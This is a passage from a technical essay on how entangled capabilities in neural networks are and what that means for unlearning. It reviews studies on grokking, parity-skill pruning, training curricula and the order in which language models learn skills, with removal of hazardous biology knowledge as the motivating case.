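Its models are tiny by current standards, and they may have trained on very little text. *Beyond Data Filtering* lists 9,689 training steps with 512 sequences of up to 1,024 tokens, or about 5.1 billion tokens at most. Wybitul and colleagues list the same number of steps and the same sequence length, but a batch size of 16. If that is the whole batch, each model processed at most 159 million tokens, which is less than one per parameter, and roughly six million of those tokens concerned biology. The 16 could instead be the batch size on each of many processors, but the learning rate is also ten times lower than in *Beyond Data Filtering*, which would suit a smaller total batch.

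### A parallel from longer training

The experiment is only weeks old and seems not to have been independently replicated yet. The closest parallel, *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (Liang and Li, 2025), is older and changes entanglement in a different way. It compared early and late versions of the same image classifiers. The late versions had "grokked", meaning their accuracy on new images rose sharply long after they had fitted the training images.

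The late versions were less entangled. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the gradients for forgotten and retained images had a cosine similarity of 0.999 in the early version and 0.426 in the late one. At a similarity of 1, a step to forget one set moves the weights in exactly the direction that would forget the other. Centered kernel alignment, which measures how similar the representations of the two sets are, fell from 0.459 to 0.129.

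Liang and Li report less collateral damage in the late versions, but their comparison does not separate the damage from a difference in starting accuracy. Before unlearning, the early ResNet classified about 79% of the retained images correctly, and the late one classified 100%. The next table gives the starting accuracy minus the accuracy after unlearning, in percentage points, for the smaller of their two forget sets.

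| Method | Early version: forgotten images | Early version: retained images | Late version: forgotten images | Late version: retained images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCRUB | 0.9 | 0.7 | 20.5 | 10.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 10.8 | 4.0 | 29.1 | 19.0 |
| Ascent combined with descent | 29.0 | 17.4 | 52.9 | 15.7 |
| Fisher forgetting | 2.7 | 2.1 | 19.6 | 0.6 |
| Fine-tuning | −11.0 | 48.9 | 9.9 | 12.1 |

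With Fisher forgetting, which adds noise to the parameters that matter for the forget set, the late version forgot much more than the early version and lost less retained accuracy. With plain gradient ascent, the late version lost more retained accuracy for each point of forgetting, even though its gradients were less similar. The late version did better with the other methods, since fine-tuning made the early version better at the images it was supposed to forget.

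The parallel therefore supports Wybitul and colleagues in most rows, though less clearly than the final accuracies suggest. The two versions also differ in training length, accuracy and how well they have memorised the images, and any of these differences could affect unlearning.

### Six outcomes from one set of counts

All six Wikipedia models learned from the same text, so they share the same joint range, correlations and counts of which subjects appear together. A forecast based only on those statistics would be the same for all six. But their measured entanglement differed about fourfold under WGA and RMU, so that forecast would be wrong by a factor of at least two for at least one model.

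Restricting the first claim to ordinary training excludes the five models that used SGTM, but not the classifiers that Liang and Li studied, because nobody steered knowledge in those networks. The images were the same in both versions, but entanglement fell as training went on.

A forecast would therefore also have to specify how long training lasts. The efficiency theory describes the best possible code, which a network may approach only late in training, if at all. Liang and Li could not get a language model, Phi-1.5, to grok as a whole on TOFU, so training may well end while a language model's subjects are still more entangled than the theory implies.

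The training data could still determine which pairs of subjects are most entangled when models are trained the same way. The six-model experiment can't test that, because it separates only biology from everything else and uses the same text for every model.

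## Shared prerequisites and the order of learning

A table of co-occurrences lists which capabilities each document requires. It doesn't show whether the network computes one capability from another, or which it learns first. Both can affect which parts of the network the capabilities share and which other capabilities break when a developer removes one.

### Skills computed from other skills

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, built an artificial task in which a hard skill depends on easy ones. The input is a string of 68 ones and zeros. The first four are switches, and each switch has its own four positions among the other 64. When one switch is on, the network must output the parity of its four positions, meaning whether they hold an odd or even number of ones. When all four are on, the network must output the parity of all sixteen positions,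 which it can do by combining the four smaller parities.

None of 40 networks trained on the hard skill alone learned it within two billion examples. When the data also included the easy skills, 27 of 40 networks learned the hard one, typically within 200 million examples.

Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first layer learns the small parities and the second combines them. Networks with two hidden layers learned faster than networks with one, as expected if this explanation is right. But easy examples also helped networks with one hidden layer, so combining parities across layers can't explain the whole benefit. The researchers call the task "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars work without training on a broad collection of text.

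If real subjects work this way, a developer who left out molecular biology might get a model that is bad at virology, even with every virology paper still in the data.

### The direction of the damage

Suppose that a network has one modular unit for each of the four small parities, and that later units combine all four to compute the parity of sixteen positions. Deleting one modular unit reduces the network's accuracy on that easy skill to chance. Accuracy on the hard skill also falls to chance, because the parity of sixteen positions is equally likely to be odd or even when the parity of four of them is unknown. Removing a modular unit can therefore damage another skill even when none of the modular units is mixed.

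A prerequisite usually leaves one corner of the co-occurrence table empty, since the dependent skill never appears without it. The co-occurrence account can represent dependence this way, and the table would look like the one for virology and molecular biology. But the co-occurrence and prerequisite accounts predict damage in opposite directions.

| Source of the damage | Removing the narrower skill | Removing the broader skill |
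|---|---|---|
| Mixed code from the virology example | The broader skill fails where a document needs both | The narrower skill survives |
| Narrower skill computed from the broader one | The broader skill survives | The narrower skill fails |

In the WMDP experiments, removing hazardous biology also harmed performance on introductory virology, the broader subject. We wouldn't expect this if hazardous biology simply depended on introductory virology. However, the forget set included ordinary virology, which could explain the harm even if the two capabilities share nothing.

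Filling in the table is also difficult, because the skills an example requires depend on how the network solves it. If the parity examples are labelled by task, the easy and hard skills never occur together, since each example belongs to one task. The corner for hard skills without easy ones is empty only if the hard examples also count as requiring the easy skills. A network that somehow learned the sixteen-position parity directly would not need the smaller ones.

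The co-occurrence table also can't show whether virology depends on molecular biology or writers just tend to discuss them together. In the second case, a few histories of quarantine will fill the empty cell for virology without molecular biology. But adding documents won't help if the network can answer virology questions only by using molecular biology, because every new virology document will require both.

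### Pruning one family of skills

Michaud and colleagues also tested how well they could keep one skill and remove another. They trained networks on two families of parity skills, each with three easy skills and one hard skill that combines them. The families shared no prerequisites and never appeared in the same example.

The researchers wanted to prune the network but keep the first family's hard skill, so they scored every hidden unit by how much removing it changed the loss on that skill, then deleted the lowest-scoring units first. Accuracy on the skill fell quickly, but another 1,000 steps of training on it restored the accuracy, even at fairly high levels of pruning. Learning the skill from scratch takes more training than that, so the remaining units must have preserved part of the mechanism.

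The researchers pruned as far as they could while still getting the kept skill back to 98% accuracy. Even then, they could often recover some of the other family's hard skill, which they had wanted to remove. Some units mattered to skills in both families.

Shared prerequisites can't explain this overlap, because there were none. The two families do use the same output to give a parity, which is one reason for the network to share units. The efficiency theory can predict either mixed or separate units from the same training data, depending on how the network represents each family's answer. If the network uses 1 for odd, −1 for even and 0 when the family is not in use, and the families are equally common, the answers form the diamond from the earlier toy example, for which mixed units are more efficient. If the network uses 1 for odd and 0 otherwise, the theory predicts separate units, as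 for virology and heraldry.

The degree of entanglement also varied greatly between random seeds. In some networks, pruning removed the second family permanently. The networks learned from the same kind of data by the same method, so a forecast from data could at best predict the average entanglement over many training runs. This variation also makes it a more serious weakness that each of the six Wikipedia models was trained only once.

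Michaud and colleagues caution that their pruning strategy is "quite simple" and that a better one might separate the skills. The strategy scores units one at a time, so if two units do the same job, deleting either changes little and both look dispensable. The researchers did separate the skills by training the networks for 10,000 more steps on the kept skill alone, with a penalty that pushes all of a unit's weights to zero together. After that, they could not recover the other skill at any level of pruning.

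They found less structure in a real language model. They pruned Llama-3.2-1B, an open model, using gradients to estimate which parts mattered least for predicting Python code. In one comparison, they removed half of the MLP units and a fifth of the residual stream's dimensions. After further training, the model's loss was about 1.3, close to the 1.301 reached by a model with randomly chosen parts removed.

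This might mean that Python has no units of its own, but the estimates were poor for part of the network. On a logarithmic scale, they correlated at 0.80 with the true effect of deleting an MLP unit but at only 0.05 with that of deleting a dimension of the stream, so choosing dimensions by them is close to choosing at random. The researchers also didn't test how pruning affected skills other than Python, so the experiment doesn't measure entanglement between two capabilities.

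### Two copying tasks learned together or apart

Co-occurrence statistics also leave out the order of the training data, which a developer can change without changing any document. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, trained two-layer transformers on two copying tasks. Each sequence contains four strings of five symbols. Each string is followed by its first symbol in some sequences and by its last symbol in others. The network must infer the rule and apply it to a fifth string.

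In the balanced curriculum, each rule applied to half of the sequences throughout training. In the imbalanced curriculum, 90% used the copy-last rule at first, and this share gradually fell to 50%. All 100 networks trained on the imbalanced curriculum learned both tasks, compared with 22 of 100 trained on the balanced one. Later comparisons left out the networks that failed.

The researchers then trained the networks to refuse one task and keep doing the other. Networks trained on the imbalanced curriculum rarely refused the task they were supposed to keep. Those trained on the balanced curriculum often refused it early in fine-tuning, then recovered.

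Bruijns and colleagues tested whether the tasks shared parts of the network by replacing the output of the second attention layer with its average. In a more precise test, called activation patching, they changed the example answers to fit the wrong rule, restored one component's original input and measured how much of the lost accuracy returned. The table gives percentages.

| Test | Balanced: copy-first | Balanced: copy-last | Imbalanced: copy-first | Imbalanced: copy-last |
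|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without second-layer attention | 51.9 | 42.9 | 2.1 | 99.1 |
| Accuracy recovered through attention keys | 99.8 | 99.3 | 81.2 | 39.0 |
| Accuracy recovered through the MLP | 0.2 | 0.1 | 54.9 | 89.3 |

The keys are numbers used in attention to determine how much weight to give each position. In the balanced networks, both tasks relied on the keys and neither relied on the MLP. In the imbalanced networks, copy-first relied more on the keys and copy-last more on the MLP, but there was a lot of overlap and the networks differed widely.

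The first row is weaker evidence of separation than it seems. The strings use 50 symbols, so a network that always copied the last symbol would score 100% on copy-last and, by chance, 2% on copy-first. The imbalanced networks scored almost exactly this, so they may copy the last symbol by default and use attention to override that. The patching results are better evidence. So is the similarity between the network's activations for the two tasks, which was close to 1 in balanced networks and close to 0 in imbalanced ones.

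Across all settings tested, networks with more specialised components refused the wrong task less often. The correlation was −0.70 in two-layer networks but only −0.21 in four-layer networks, where specialisation accounts for about 4% of the variation. This supports the claim that sharing components causes collateral damage, though the link may weaken as networks get deeper.

### Whether the totals were equal

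The two curricula in the copying experiment differed in their total amount of copy-first data as well as its order, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of order. The imbalanced curriculum kept copy-first at 10% of the sequences for 10 passes through the data, raised it steadily to 50% over the next 80, and held it there for 30. Copy-first therefore averaged one third of the sequences, compared with half in the balanced curriculum.

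A control experiment suggests that presentation order isn't essential. Bruijns and colleagues trained some networks on a constant mixture of 15% of one task and 85% of the other. These networks also learned both tasks, one after the other, and refused the wrong task less. The common factor seems to be that the networks learned the tasks at different times, which a developer can bring about by changing only how often each task appears.

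This is a problem for a forecast based on the joint range. Every sequence requires exactly one of the two rules, so the joint range is the same whether the mixture is 50:50 or 15:85. The theory gives raw frequency no separate role, but here frequency apparently affected which parts the tasks shared.

Bruijns and colleagues did match the totals in another experiment. They trained networks on short descriptions of people, with rules such as "anyone named Bob is a builder". In the balanced curriculum, the share of training examples that broke a rule stayed at 40%. In the imbalanced one, it rose from 5% to 80%, on a schedule that averaged 40%. All the networks then trained only on sentences that followed the rules. When the researchers gave them prompts that triggered a rule, networks from the imbalanced curriculum were less likely to break it.

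Reversing the order, from 80% down to 5%, did as badly as a constant 80%, so order mattered even when the totals were the same. But this experiment measured how strongly rule-following depended on attention in the first layer, not whether two capabilities shared units. Neither experiment both matched the totals and measured how entangled two tasks were.

Other work confirms that training order can have a lasting effect. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of identical networks on the digits 0 to 4 and 5 to 9 in opposite orders, then gave both the same training on all ten digits. After 50,000 further updates, their accuracy differed by only 0.18 percentage points on average, but their representations still differed, scoring 0.19 on a measure based on centered kernel alignment, where 0 means no measured difference. This measure compares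 the two networks with each other, so it can't show whether either network's skills were more entangled.

Order also affects language models trained on ordinary text. In *What Should Data Teach?*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave models with 160 million parameters the same selected texts in different orders. The texts exercised a skill that involves finding an earlier occurrence of a word and retrieving what followed it. Models that saw examples of the whole skill first, and then examples that concentrated on the search step, predicted mathematics and code better than models that saw the two kinds mixed, but they did not predict web text better. This study, like Mutlu's, did not measure entanglement.

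### Skills that emerge together in language models

Developers usually shuffle most of their training text, but a model still learns some skills before others. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones through the training of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. A simple task might be to turn "run" into "running", and a composite one to turn it into "RUNNING".

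Composite tasks emerged no earlier than their components in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases the composite emerged before one component, and in three it emerged before both. A model can evidently pass a composite test before it passes the test for a supposed prerequisite, so a dependency that seems obvious to a person may not hold for the model.

The models learned skills in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, although they came from four families and had different training data. If this order affects what the skills share, a developer could perhaps estimate it from an earlier model and add it to the forecast.

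Liu and colleagues then tested whether tasks with similar representations also have similar learning curves. They represented each task by the model's average activations on prompts it answered correctly. They hid the learning curve of one composite task at a time and predicted it from the curves of tasks with similar representations. The squared correlation between predicted and actual curves averaged 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model.

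These correlations probably overstate the connection, because most learning curves rise and any two rising curves correlate to some degree. The average error is more informative. It rose in every model when the researchers predicted from simple tasks only. In OLMo-2 7B, for example, it rose from 0.07 to 0.21 on an accuracy scale of 0 to 1. The learning curves of composite tasks therefore share something that their simple components don't capture. This could be because composite tasks resemble one another more than they resemble their own prerequisites, but Liu and colleagues didn't compare those similarities directly or remove any skills.

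### When dependence and order disagree

The order in which a model learns capabilities can change how entangled they become even when their total co-occurrence counts stay the same, so a forecast based on totals can miss this effect. A developer could partly fix this by making a separate table of co-occurrence counts for each stage of training. For instance, if a model saw all of its molecular biology before any virology, the first table would contain no virology. But when the text is shuffled, the tables are roughly the same at every stage, so they don't show which skills the model learns earlier than others.

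The two causes also lead to opposite predictions about how entangled a skill will be with its prerequisite. A model will usually learn the prerequisite first, and the copying experiments suggest that learning two tasks at different times helps keep them apart. Dependence, however, implies that the later skill will reuse the parts of the model that perform the earlier one.

The copying tasks may have separated because neither depends on the other. If virology does depend on molecular biology, a model that learns virology later probably won't develop a separate mechanism for it, and a developer who removes molecular biology should expect to lose virology as well.
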